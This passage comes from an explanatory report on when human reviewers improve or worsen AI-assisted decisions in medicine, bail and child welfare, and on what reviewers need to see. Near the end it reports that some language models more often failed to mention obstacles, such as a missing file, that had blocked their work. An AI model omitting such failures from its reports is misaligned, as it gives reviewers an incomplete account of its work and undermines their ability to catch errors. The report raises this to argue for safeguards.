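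In a yes-or-no decision r is always 1, because rejecting the wrong answer leaves only the right one. With more options, a person who rejects a wrong answer must still find the right one. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 test items that the system passed to people because the AI had low confidence. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its suggestion adopted it 61% of the time. When they rejected it, they found the right answer only 28.9% of the time, so they corrected about one in nine of the AI's wrong suggestions.

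The override rate is a poor measure of whether overrides improve decisions. The reviewer in the worked example overrides 7.75% of recommendations. With the same number of overrides, she could have fixed all 50 errors and spoiled only 27.5 correct answers, or fixed none and spoiled 77.5. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) makes the same point about how often people follow an AI. In its example, people who follow the AI equally often can have an accuracy anywhere from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which recommendations they reject.

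A reviewer who lowers accuracy can still reduce total harm if the AI's errors are more harmful than her wrong overrides. If fixing an AI error prevents A units of harm and a wrong override causes B units, the net benefit per case is e·s·r·A − (1 − e)·f·B. For the 1,000 cases with a 5% error rate, the total is 30A − 47.5B, which is positive when A is more than about 1.6 times B. Suppose the AI's errors are missed cancers, the wrong overrides lead to unnecessary follow-up scans, and a missed cancer is ten times as bad as an unnecessary scan. If each unnecessary scan counts as one unit of harm, the reviewer prevents a net 252.5 units, so the hospital should keep her.

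A reviewer can also improve accuracy and still do more harm than good. With f = 2%, she fixes 30 errors and creates 19, but if each wrong override does twice as much harm as each error she fixes, she leaves people worse off. When a mistaken override could bring down an aircraft and there are only seconds to judge, it can make sense to forbid overriding altogether, as with the rule that pilots obey collision advisories.

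### How people with AI compare with AI alone

Few organisations know their own values of s and f, but many experiments have measured the end result. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse by 0.23 than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone.

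The effect of combining people with AI differed greatly depending on which was better at the task alone. When people were better, adding the AI raised performance above that of either alone, with a gain of 0.46. When the AI was better, adding people lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is the arrangement the override formula describes. Performance fell in tasks where participants chose from a fixed set of options. In tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, there was a small gain that could have been due to chance.

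Most of those experiments predate today's language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. By October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers, which had almost no overlap with the earlier set. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35.

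Only 54 of the experiments behind the newer figures measured the AI alone, and excluding the outliers among them reduced the shortfall to 0.20. The researchers checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process. Still, two nearly separate bodies of evidence, about quite different kinds of AI, support the same conclusion. Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, though this is a correlation across studies that differed in many other ways.

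The medical evidence fits the pattern but is thinner than either side's confident claims suggest. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 52 clinical studies and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that the pair rarely achieves full complementarity. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten eligible studies of clinicians working with language models. Two of them together showed a gain of about five percentage points on scores for diagnosis and management, but the predicted effect in a new setting ranged from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. In studies that also tested the model alone, clinicians using the model did not always outperform it.

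The AI-alone test now matters for forecasting as well as for narrow tasks such as reading images, because AI now rivals professional forecasters. An investment committee that overrules a model's forecast because it feels differently about the market needs the same evidence about its overrides as a radiologist does.

### Judges who overrule a risk score

Courts offer unusually good evidence on overrides, because American judges often see a risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant and frequently ignore it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. It compares each judge with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants, since a lenient judge will see more missed court dates and new arrests than a strict one, however well she predicts. Nobody can observe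 what detained defendants would have done if released, so the study estimates this by comparing judges of differing leniency, to whom the court assigned cases more or less at random.

On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10% did better. Nearly 70% chose their overrides no better than chance.

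The good judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the weaker judges did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The two groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked, which improved decisions only when the judge could tell which parts of it mattered. In a survey, the good judges gave far more weight to mental health, substance abuse and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the weaker judges gave far more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants just after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

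A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, reported in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), suggests the opposite. It randomised whether a judge saw the recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age and criminal history. The judge disagreed with the recommendation in 24.5% of cases when it was shown and 30.1% when it was not. Seeing it did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, but following it automatically would probably have made them worse, mainly by imposing cash bail on more people who would have stayed out of trouble.

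Part of the contrast may come from how the researchers treated leniency. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested only whether judges or the algorithm better identified risky defendants. In Dane County, the algorithm was harsher than the judge and did worse because it called for needless bail. A county could fix that without human review by changing the threshold at which the tool recommends bail. The trial also involved a single judge, who may have been one of the better ones. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, concludes that these tools have so far had modest effects at most on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

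### When child-welfare workers caught bad scores

The most encouraging evidence for human review comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In August 2016 the county began giving the staff who screen calls about possible child abuse a score from 1 to 20, which estimated the risk that authorities would later remove the child from home or receive another report. If the removal score reached 18, staff needed a supervisor's approval to decline an investigation. The county later discovered that the system had miscalculated some inputs and so had shown staff some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had done.

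Call screeners often seemed to know when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they referred almost 60% of those whose true score was higher for investigation, and only about 30% of the rest. The investigators who then visited the families offered services in more than half of the underrated cases, compared with 15% of the others, so the screeners had probably noticed a real difference between the cases.

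Staff were less good at correcting scores that were too high. They declined to investigate 34% of all cases the system flagged for mandatory investigation, and 43% of those it flagged by mistake. They could evidently recognize mistaken flags to some extent, but they still investigated most of them. A follow-up by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) confirmed the overall pattern with regressions and found a slight automation bias where declining a case required a supervisor's approval.

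A "wrong" score in this research is one that differs from what the model should have calculated, which may not match the child's real danger. The study was also retrospective, so the researchers could only suggest why staff did so well. Their explanation is mostly about access to information:

- Staff knew what the caller had said, which the score did not take into account.
- They could open the county's records directly. When the fault turned a family's history into a zero, the correct history was still there to read.
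- They had time to look, and had learned to judge cases before the tool existed.

Staff could do all of this without understanding the model or even suspecting a fault, because they had another way to check the facts that the fault did not affect. A reviewer who sees only the AI's summary of a file would not have had this. It is less clear whether showing only a score, without reasons, helped. The researchers point out that showing the inputs might have exposed the fault, or might have persuaded staff that they didn't need to check the records.

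Randomised trials have since shown that a score can help this kind of worker without replacing her judgment. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) gave teams of social workers access to a similar score for a random selection of 4,681 reported families. Children whose cases the teams decided with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, though the teams investigated no more families overall. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, a trial with 4,752 referrals, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) found fewer later reports of maltreatment when supervisors in Northampton County received a score.

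Both trials passed the human-alone test. Neither trial had an algorithm decide by itself, which Grimon and Mills say would have been legally and practically infeasible. They instead estimated what the algorithm would have done and concluded that the teams probably did better. The teams' notes suggest this was because, with each family's history already condensed into a number, they spent more of their discussion on what had changed since.

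### The case for removing the reviewer

In medicine, some researchers now think that human reviewers should be removed. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (JAMA, August 2026), the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue that AI alone is likely to provide better care than physicians or physician-AI teams in cognitive tasks such as diagnosis and choosing tests. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for use in some workflows by 2030.

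They argue first that AI already matches or beats physicians at these tasks. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises the evidence. OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a 302-case subset. In a randomised trial, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

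The second step in the argument is that once AI is consistently better than physicians, their corrections will make its decisions worse. Comparisons of AI with unaided physicians cannot show this, so the paper cites Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis and the review by Liu and colleagues. The paper attributes the harm to physicians' distrust of algorithms and the loss of skill that comes from relying on them. The override formula shows that even without either problem, a reviewer whose ability stays the same will eventually do more harm than good as e falls.

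The arithmetic is sound, but it applies to a reviewer who may overrule any recommendation for any reason. A hospital could instead ask the physician to review only the cases where she has information the model lacks. The meta-analyses average over many arrangements, so they don't show that this one fails. Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, who make the argument, also have a stake in the answer, since Neal runs the health-care company Curai Health and Vinod has invested in it and in OpenAI.

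Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians*", objects to the first step because many of the studies score separate tasks, often with simulated patients, and medicine has a long history of improving such measures without improving patients' health. In a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care, a language model improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans, but treatment failed just as often. The objection applies to human reviewers too, because if accuracy on written cases is a poor guide to patients' health, it can't show that physicians' involvement helps patients either.

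The law professor W. Nicholson Price II makes a more cautious argument for a similar conclusion. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, he thinks most clinicians lack the time and expertise to check each recommendation, and that a safety system should not depend on them. He would have regulators test medical AI with minimal clinical oversight, then have experts audit random samples once it is in use. In the meantime, hospitals should give clinicians in the loop narrow, clearly defined duties.

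Spot checks can work well for common failures. If a model's error rate rises from 1% to 5%, an expert who carefully audits 100 random cases will find four or more errors about 74% of the time, compared with about 2% of the time at the original rate. But the audit does nothing for patients whose cases fall outside the sample. It also usually misses rare failures. If a model fails on one patient in 2,000, a sample of 100 would include such a patient only about 5% of the time.

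#### Shifted populations

An AI's error rate depends on where and when it is used, as well as on the model. Price cites an algorithm that detected pneumonia well at the hospital that developed it but failed at others, because it had learned features of the original hospital's physical environment. The reviewer in the table makes decisions worse when e is 5% and better when it is 10%, with a break-even point at about 7.7%. She could therefore make decisions worse at the hospital where the developers tested the model but improve them at another hospital where the model errs more often.

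This is a good reason for a hospital to measure e on its own patients before removing any reviewers. It is a weaker reason to keep reviewers permanently, because clinicians often fail to notice that a model is flawed, even when given explanations meant to reveal the flaw.

#### Context the model lacks

Allegheny's call screeners, the best bail judges and the German bank advisor whose customer was on severance pay all had facts that the system did not. This is the most persuasive reason to keep a human reviewer, and it suggests keeping one where she has such facts. But the advantage may not last. The tools in those studies worked from records and form fields. A language model can also read call notes, and each document an institution adds to its input removes one of the reviewer's reasons for overriding it. The reviewer keeps an advantage where she can ask a new question, examine the patient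 or visit the home.

#### Shared failures across sites

A model's blind spot can harm more patients than a doctor's because the model makes the same mistake at every hospital that uses it. Clinicians can limit this harm only if their mistakes differ from the model's, and there is some evidence that they do. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined people and AI models did better than either medical professionals or AI systems alone, because the people and the models made systematically different errors.

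That supports combining diagnoses made separately, which is different from asking one busy doctor to approve the AI's diagnosis. A doctor who reads the model's answer first may adopt its mistake, in which case the second opinion adds nothing. Hospitals could also get some of the same protection by running a second model, if it tends to make different mistakes from the first.

#### Contested values

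The formula assumes that everyone agrees on what an error is, which isn't true in child protection. The tool that Grimon and Mills tested predicted which children authorities would place in foster care, while the social workers also seem to have considered which children an investigation would help. A family with a high score may already be receiving all the help the agency can offer. Rejecting the score in that case is not a mistake, even if the prediction comes true.

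Fairness raises the same difficulty. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022) found that Allegheny's workers reduced the racial disparity that the tool would have produced alone. The tool was 4.5% more accurate than the workers in one analysis and 2% less accurate in another, and the researchers no longer think the data can settle which was better. If the workers gave up a little accuracy for a smaller disparity, no formula can determine whether that was worth it. Human discretion does not guarantee better values, as the bail judges who gave weight to race show, but a county can at least ask a judge for reasons or write its own priorities into the threshold.

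#### Accountability

John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Axios that "physicians have to be in the loop" because health care is delivered to people (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). Patients may well want a person who answers for their treatment. The medical reference service epocrates notes that current regulation and liability rules also assume a supervising human, and that insurers have no payment category for care without a clinician.

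Having a doctor to blame does not make care safer. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst while an AI tool flags it as probably cancerous. Accepting the flag may lead to a needless biopsy, but overriding it means extra documentation, a worried patient and liability if the tool was right. Toro-Tobon argues that this arrangement shifts responsibility for the AI's safety from developers to doctors. A hospital that keeps the endocrinologist in the loop mainly to have someone answerable could instead accept liability for the tool itself, or require the developer to, and ask her to review only the nodules where her examination adds something.

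## What must reviewers see to judge AI advice?

An endocrinologist who disagrees with an AI tool about a thyroid nodule has to decide which of them is more likely to be right. She can base her own view on her examination, but to assess the tool's advice she depends on what the developer and the hospital show her. They could mean four different things by "transparency".

Gaube and colleagues use the worked example of a tool that checks head scans for bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of bleeding. The table applies the four kinds of transparency to such a tool, with invented details.

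| Kind of transparency | Example | Who needs it most |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence behind this recommendation | The slices of the scan that show signs of bleeding | The radiologist reading the scan |
| Uncertainty | A 70% probability of bleeding, or a notice that the tool could not read the scan | The radiologist, and whoever decides which scans get a second reading |
| Tested limits and current performance | No tests on children; 8% of bleeds missed in the past three months | The hospital, which should pass a short version to the radiologist |
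| Disclosure that AI shaped the decision | A line in the report stating that software flagged the scan | The patient, and any doctor who later relies on the report |

A radiologist needs to see both the region an AI tool highlights on a patient's scan and the tool's quarterly miss rates. The highlight shows her where the suspicious spot is, but she needs the miss rates to see that the tool has missed more bleeds since the hospital replaced its scanner.

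Disclosure must come first, because people can't question advice they don't know about. The European Data Protection Supervisor warns that people may be unaware that an automated system is making decisions about them. Some laws give them a right to an explanation. Professionals can also be unaware of automation. Boeing 737 MAX pilots could not judge a flight-control function that nobody had told them about, and a surgeon may not know that software drafted the radiology report she is reading.

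People may assume a tool is reliable when nobody describes its limits. Vinas and colleagues suspect that the physicians in their drug experiments believed the AI was validated and free of errors.

A single accuracy figure can also mislead. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients, and the AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator. Five patients are too few to estimate that range precisely, but a hospital shouldn't expect an accuracy figure from curated images to hold for whatever image an operator captures.

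### Why explanations often fail

The US Food and Drug Administration has called for developers of medical AI to make its logic transparent or explainable, so that clinicians can review the reasoning. In a 2023 JAMA paper, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations would protect clinicians from a biased model.

University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a study in which 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed written cases of acute respiratory failure. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The clinicians saw AI predictions, some from a reasonably accurate model and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians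 also saw a heat map marking the areas of the chest X-ray that the prediction was based on.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 points with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 points with them, even though the maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

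*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a position paper that favours verification over explanation, cites the 9.1-point drop as evidence against explanations. But clinicians without heat maps did about two points worse. That gap could be chance, and the plausible effect of the maps ranges from 2.7 points of harm to 7.2 points of benefit. So the experiment did not show that heat maps protect clinicians from a biased model, but it gave no sign that the maps made things worse.

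A heat map shows which parts of an image the model relied on, but the clinician has to work out what the model detected there. Bones and lungs overlap on a chest X-ray, so a highlighted patch may look like a sensible place to search for pneumonia even if the model was responding to bone density.

A study of brain scans found a similar result. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, rated only eight of its studies as having a low risk of bias. In one of those, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 scans in three steps. They were right 82.5% of the time alone and 87.7% with the AI's prediction. Adding a map of the pixels that influenced the prediction raised their accuracy to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement.

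An experiment on used-car prices shows more clearly what explanations do. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge prices with an AI advisor that was right 75% of the time. The advisor combined separate assessments of each car's photos and specifications. Participants saw its overall advice alone, with written explanations, with the two assessments, or with both.

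With explanations, people followed correct advice 74.6% of the time, compared with 69.9% without. They did not get better at rejecting wrong advice, which they did 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be chance. Their accuracy still rose, because correct advice was three times as common as wrong advice:

0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3 ≈ 2.9 percentage points

More worryingly, when the photo and specification assessments agreed, people who could see the separate assessments rejected only 25.0% of wrong advice, compared with 37.5% for people who could not. The agreement did not indicate whether the advice was right, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether or not the assessments agreed. Both assessments also came from the same model. When the assessments conflicted, seeing the conflict did not change what people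 did.

Across all the cars, showing the assessments raised acceptance of correct advice by 4.9 points and lowered rejection of wrong advice by 6.1 points. If those shifts held elsewhere, overall accuracy would rise wherever the AI was right more than about 55% of the time. An institution that judged the display by overall accuracy would probably approve it, even though its reviewers would catch fewer of the AI's errors.

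Mishra's participants were ordinary car buyers, and experts may be harder to sway. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues in which explanations, including some written by language models, increased automation bias among lay people. Experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

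Some explanations help. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) reports that 76 participants were more accurate with explanations than with the AI's predictions alone. Strong and colleagues describe a clinician study in which explanations improved a combined score for accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones.

The format of an explanation matters too. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) summarises an experiment by Prinster and colleagues, who found that radiologists did better with explanations based on features of the individual image than with comparisons to typical cases. The explanations based on individual features also made radiologists readier to accept the AI's advice, largely without their realising it.

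Mishra and colleagues draw on Fok and Weld's idea that an explanation is most useful when a person can use it to confirm or reject the answer. For a busy reviewer, checking the advice must take less time than doing the task again. A radiologist who reads "possible bleed, slice 14" can look at slice 14 in seconds. If she reads that image texture contributed 31% of the score, she doesn't know where to look and can only check the advice properly by reading the whole scan.

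Checking AI advice can take more effort than working without it. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (Du, Paluch and colleagues, 2024) describes a patient using GPT-4 for self-diagnosis while a doctor assessed its answers. The doctor reported that checking the answers took more effort than making the diagnosis without them. This was one doctor and an old model, but the problem is general. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) notes that people are more likely to defer to an AI when its output is harder to verify. People may therefore do the least checking on the advice that needs it most.

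An all-clear is especially hard to check quickly. To confirm that a scan shows no bleeding, the radiologist has to look at all of it, which is the work the tool was supposed to save.

Developers can test whether an explanation carries any information. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers replaced the reasons for an insulin dose with shuffled ones in ten cases, without telling the clinicians, and compared the effects of the real and shuffled reasons. If clinicians accept a dose just as readily with shuffled reasons, the real ones are not helping them judge it.

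### Confidence scores and abstention

A confidence score is calibrated if, for example, advice scored at 80% is right about 80% of the time. Reviewers' own confidence is a poor substitute for a calibrated score. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one, but their confidence did not track whether the AI was right.

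Suppose an AI reads 1,000 scans, with 98% confidence on 800 and 70% on the other 200. If the scores are calibrated, it makes 16 errors in the first group and 60 in the second. A radiologist who is right 85% of the time in both groups should accept the AI's answers in the first group, where she would make 120 errors. She should read the other 200 scans herself, because she would make only 30 errors there. Together they make 46 errors, compared with 76 for the AI alone and 150 for her alone.

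This works only if the score separates easy scans from hard ones. A system that gave every scan a score of 92.4% would be perfectly calibrated overall but would not help in choosing which scans to read. The radiologist also has to be good at reading the scans that the AI is more likely to get wrong. If she were right on only 70% of them, her reading them would not improve accuracy.

The same reasoning shows when a system should abstain, meaning that it gives no answer and refers the case to a person. Let p be the AI's chance of being right and q the reviewer's chance of being right without it. Let c be the cost of her review and L the cost of a wrong decision. Using the AI's answer has an expected cost of (1 − p)·L, and referring the case has an expected cost of c + (1 − q)·L. The system should abstain when

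p < q − c/L

If the reviewer is right 85% of the time and her review costs a twentieth as much as an error, the system should refer a case to her when its own answer is less than 80% likely to be right. If errors are so costly that the cost of her time is negligible, the system should refer every case in which she is more likely to be right than it is.

A cut-off does not help when the score is wrong, which is a particular risk when inputs differ from those in the tests. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* therefore recommends checking image quality and having the tool explicitly abstain on unsupported inputs. For example, a tool tested only on adults should reject a child's scan, however high the score.

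The EDPS points out that an AI system may detect high uncertainty and still carry on, unless its designers have built in a way to hand the case over to a person. It gives the example of a welfare system that should alert an official when an applicant's income records conflict with the declared income.

Many leading language models guess when they should abstain. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a set of factual questions in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, which also include partial answers and refusals.

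Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports November rates at maximum effort of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Gemini 4 Argon's rate was only 4%, as was Carbon's at a lower effort setting, so a capable model doesn't have to guess as often as the GPT and Claude models did.

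These rates measure how often a model guesses wrongly when it doesn't know the answer, and they are easy to mistake for overall error rates. For example, a model that knows the answers to 70 of 100 questions and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest would give about 18 wrong answers, while one that knows only 50 but guesses wrongly on 4% of the rest would give two. When the first model answers, it is wrong about one time in five, compared with about one in 26 for the second. A reviewer who can look up missing answers might reasonably prefer the model that knows less. The benchmark tests recall of facts, though, so a hospital would still have to test how a model behaves when it works from patients' records.

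### When a language model writes the reasons

When a language model gives reasons for its answer, it generates them as text, just as it generates the answer. Nothing guarantees that they match what produced the answer, though readers naturally assume they do. For example, a model might recommend antibiotics because the patient's record resembles others in which doctors prescribed them, but cite a raised white-cell count because doctors usually cite one. That reason may be medically sound and still be useless for predicting when the model will fail. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, similarly criticizes written rationales and heat maps, which can make a system look more interpretable than it is.

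Hospital staff can test whether a stated reason affected the model's recommendation by changing the relevant fact and rerunning the case. If the rationale cites an abnormal white-cell count, they can substitute a normal one. If the recommendation stays the same, the count was probably not decisive, although other findings may have been enough to produce the same result. A reviewer with one patient in front of her has no time for this, but she can check the rationale's important claims about the patient. A rationale can be a good argument for the recommendation even if it played no part in producing it.

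A bad argument can also persuade. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations from a language model increased physicians' agreement with diagnoses, even though the explanations contained a non-trivial number of errors.

Citations at least give the reviewer something to check. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and links its answers to them. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions alone. For each question, they then saw CORA's answer, rated whether each cited source supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

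The citations helped indicate whether CORA was right. It answered 92.9% of questions correctly when a majority of the physicians who rated the question found a supporting citation, and 65.8% when they did not. But apparent support also made CORA's mistakes more convincing. When a physician had been right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no supporting citation, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought they saw one.

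Those numbers are small, and the citations were not assigned at random. Some physicians may have judged a source supportive because the answer had already convinced them. General distrust of citations would not have helped. In 144 cases, a citation seemed to support CORA and only one of CORA and the physician was right. CORA was right in 121 of them. To catch the other 23, physicians would have needed a more specific warning, such as a note that the source described a different group of patients, or a conflicting second source.

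Fluent prose can also hide gaps in what a model read. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A doctor who reads a summary of a patient's history cannot tell from the prose that the model never opened the cardiology letter. The software around the model should therefore list which documents the model opened and which it could not, instead of relying on the model to mention them.

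### What to show beside one head scan

Mishra and colleagues suggest showing separate assessments only when they conflict, and explaining what the conflict implies about reliability and why the photos and specifications support different conclusions. They have not tested this, but they cite an experiment in which people gave their own opinions on separate aspects of a decision and discussed the conflicts with the system. Those people relied on the advice more appropriately than people who saw conventional explanations. However, another study they cite found that adding each model's reasons to a simple warning of disagreement could increase over-reliance.

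This is a reason to give a radiologist a short display focused on where she and the AI differ. After reading a head scan for bleeding, she might see the following example, whose details and figures are invented.

| On the screen | Content |
|---|---|
| Your reading | No bleed, recorded at 10:42 before the AI result appeared |
| AI recommendation | Urgent second look: possible small bleed, left temporal lobe |
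| Where you differ | Slices 14 to 16 only. One click opens the original images, with the AI's outline switched off |
| Evidence against a bleed | The bright area lies close to the skull base, where bone can cause a similar streak |
| Confidence | 70%. Of the last 200 scans here with a score between 65% and 75%, 142 showed a bleed |
| What the AI used | All slices of today's scan. It did not use earlier scans, clinical notes or the medication list |
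| Tested limits | Tested on adults at this hospital. Not tested after brain surgery |
| Recent performance | Found 92 of 100 bleeds in the past three months |

The radiologist can check the recommendation by looking at three slices, which takes far less work than reading the scan again. The list of inputs also shows her where she may know more than the AI. For example, if the patient takes a blood thinner, she has a reason to worry about even a small bleed, and the score does not account for that reason.

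The display leaves out a written rationale because the images are better evidence. It also leaves out a heat map of the whole brain, which would give the radiologist more to look at without helping her judge the disputed spot. The hospital should store her first reading, the AI's result and her final decision so that it can count both the correct readings she abandoned and the mistakes she fixed. The patient needs only a sentence in the report stating that software flagged the scan and naming the radiologist who decided.

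When the AI finds nothing, the screen should read "No bleed flagged; this tool misses about 8 in 100" rather than show a blank space or a green tick. If the AI could not process the scan, the screen should read "Not assessed", in a form that nobody could mistake for an all-clear.

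## Which review procedures keep human judgment independent?

The radiologist in the head-scan example records her own reading before the AI's result appears. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept advice. Doctors used checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose before *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI.

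Researchers showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing them.

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately picked the right ingredient 8% of the time. Those who first had to answer, wait or click before seeing it were right 27% of the time, and people without AI were right 49% of the time. These extra steps, known as cognitive forcing, therefore recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. The three versions did not differ significantly, so a pause may help as much as committing to an answer.

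Overall accuracy was about the same with forcing (57% compared with 56%). A quarter of the suggestions were wrong, so these averages imply that people under forcing did about five points worse when the suggestion was right. People also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that protected them best, so a hospital that adopts such designs should expect complaints from its staff.

Later results are mixed. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, trainee teachers chose lesson plans more accurately if they made their own judgment before seeing the AI's, mostly when the AI was wrong. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing procedures failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They failed particularly among participants who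 do not enjoy effortful thinking.

### What happened when the AI broke down

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether judging a case before seeing the AI's advice would protect patients when the AI fails. Their 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 experienced doctors. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI they had been told was 96% accurate.

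Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The others listened first, gave an answer and a confidence rating, then saw the AI's answer and could listen again and revise their own.

The researchers had edited the AI's answers so that its accuracy fell from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60% on the next ten, 50% on the third ten and 0% on the last ten. For the last ten, the on-screen image of the sound also came from a different recording, as a further clue that something was broken.

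Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, those who judged before seeing the AI's answer were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The unaided first answers of the human-first group had not become significantly worse, so these participants had formed a usable judgment and then abandoned it.

Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 reported it when asked directly about changes. The human-first group lost confidence in their own first answers, although those answers were as good as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

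Deferring to an AI with that record would have been sensible. If a doctor is right with probability h, the AI with probability a, and their errors are unrelated, then when they disagree on a yes-or-no question the AI is right with probability

a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

Suppose the doctor is right 75% of the time. If the AI really is 96% accurate, it is right in 89% of their disagreements, and she should usually switch. If its accuracy has fallen to 50%, it is right in only 25% of them, and she should usually keep her answer. Recording her own answer first does not tell her which situation she is in, so she also needs an up-to-date accuracy figure for the AI or some fact about the case that shows who is right.

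The result has several limits:

- **Size.** Each group had 24 people. The study's test of whether the groups diverged over the four blocks was significant (p = 0.037), but a simple comparison of the last block, using the reported averages and spreads, gives a p-value of about 0.09. It would be rash to conclude that judging first does harm.
- **An extreme failure.** In the last block, the AI contradicted every correct first answer and confirmed every wrong one, so taking its advice could only hurt. Real faults are usually subtler or come and go.
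- **A fixed order.** Everyone met the blocks in the same sequence, and the AI's collapse coincided with the mismatched images, so the study cannot separate their effects.
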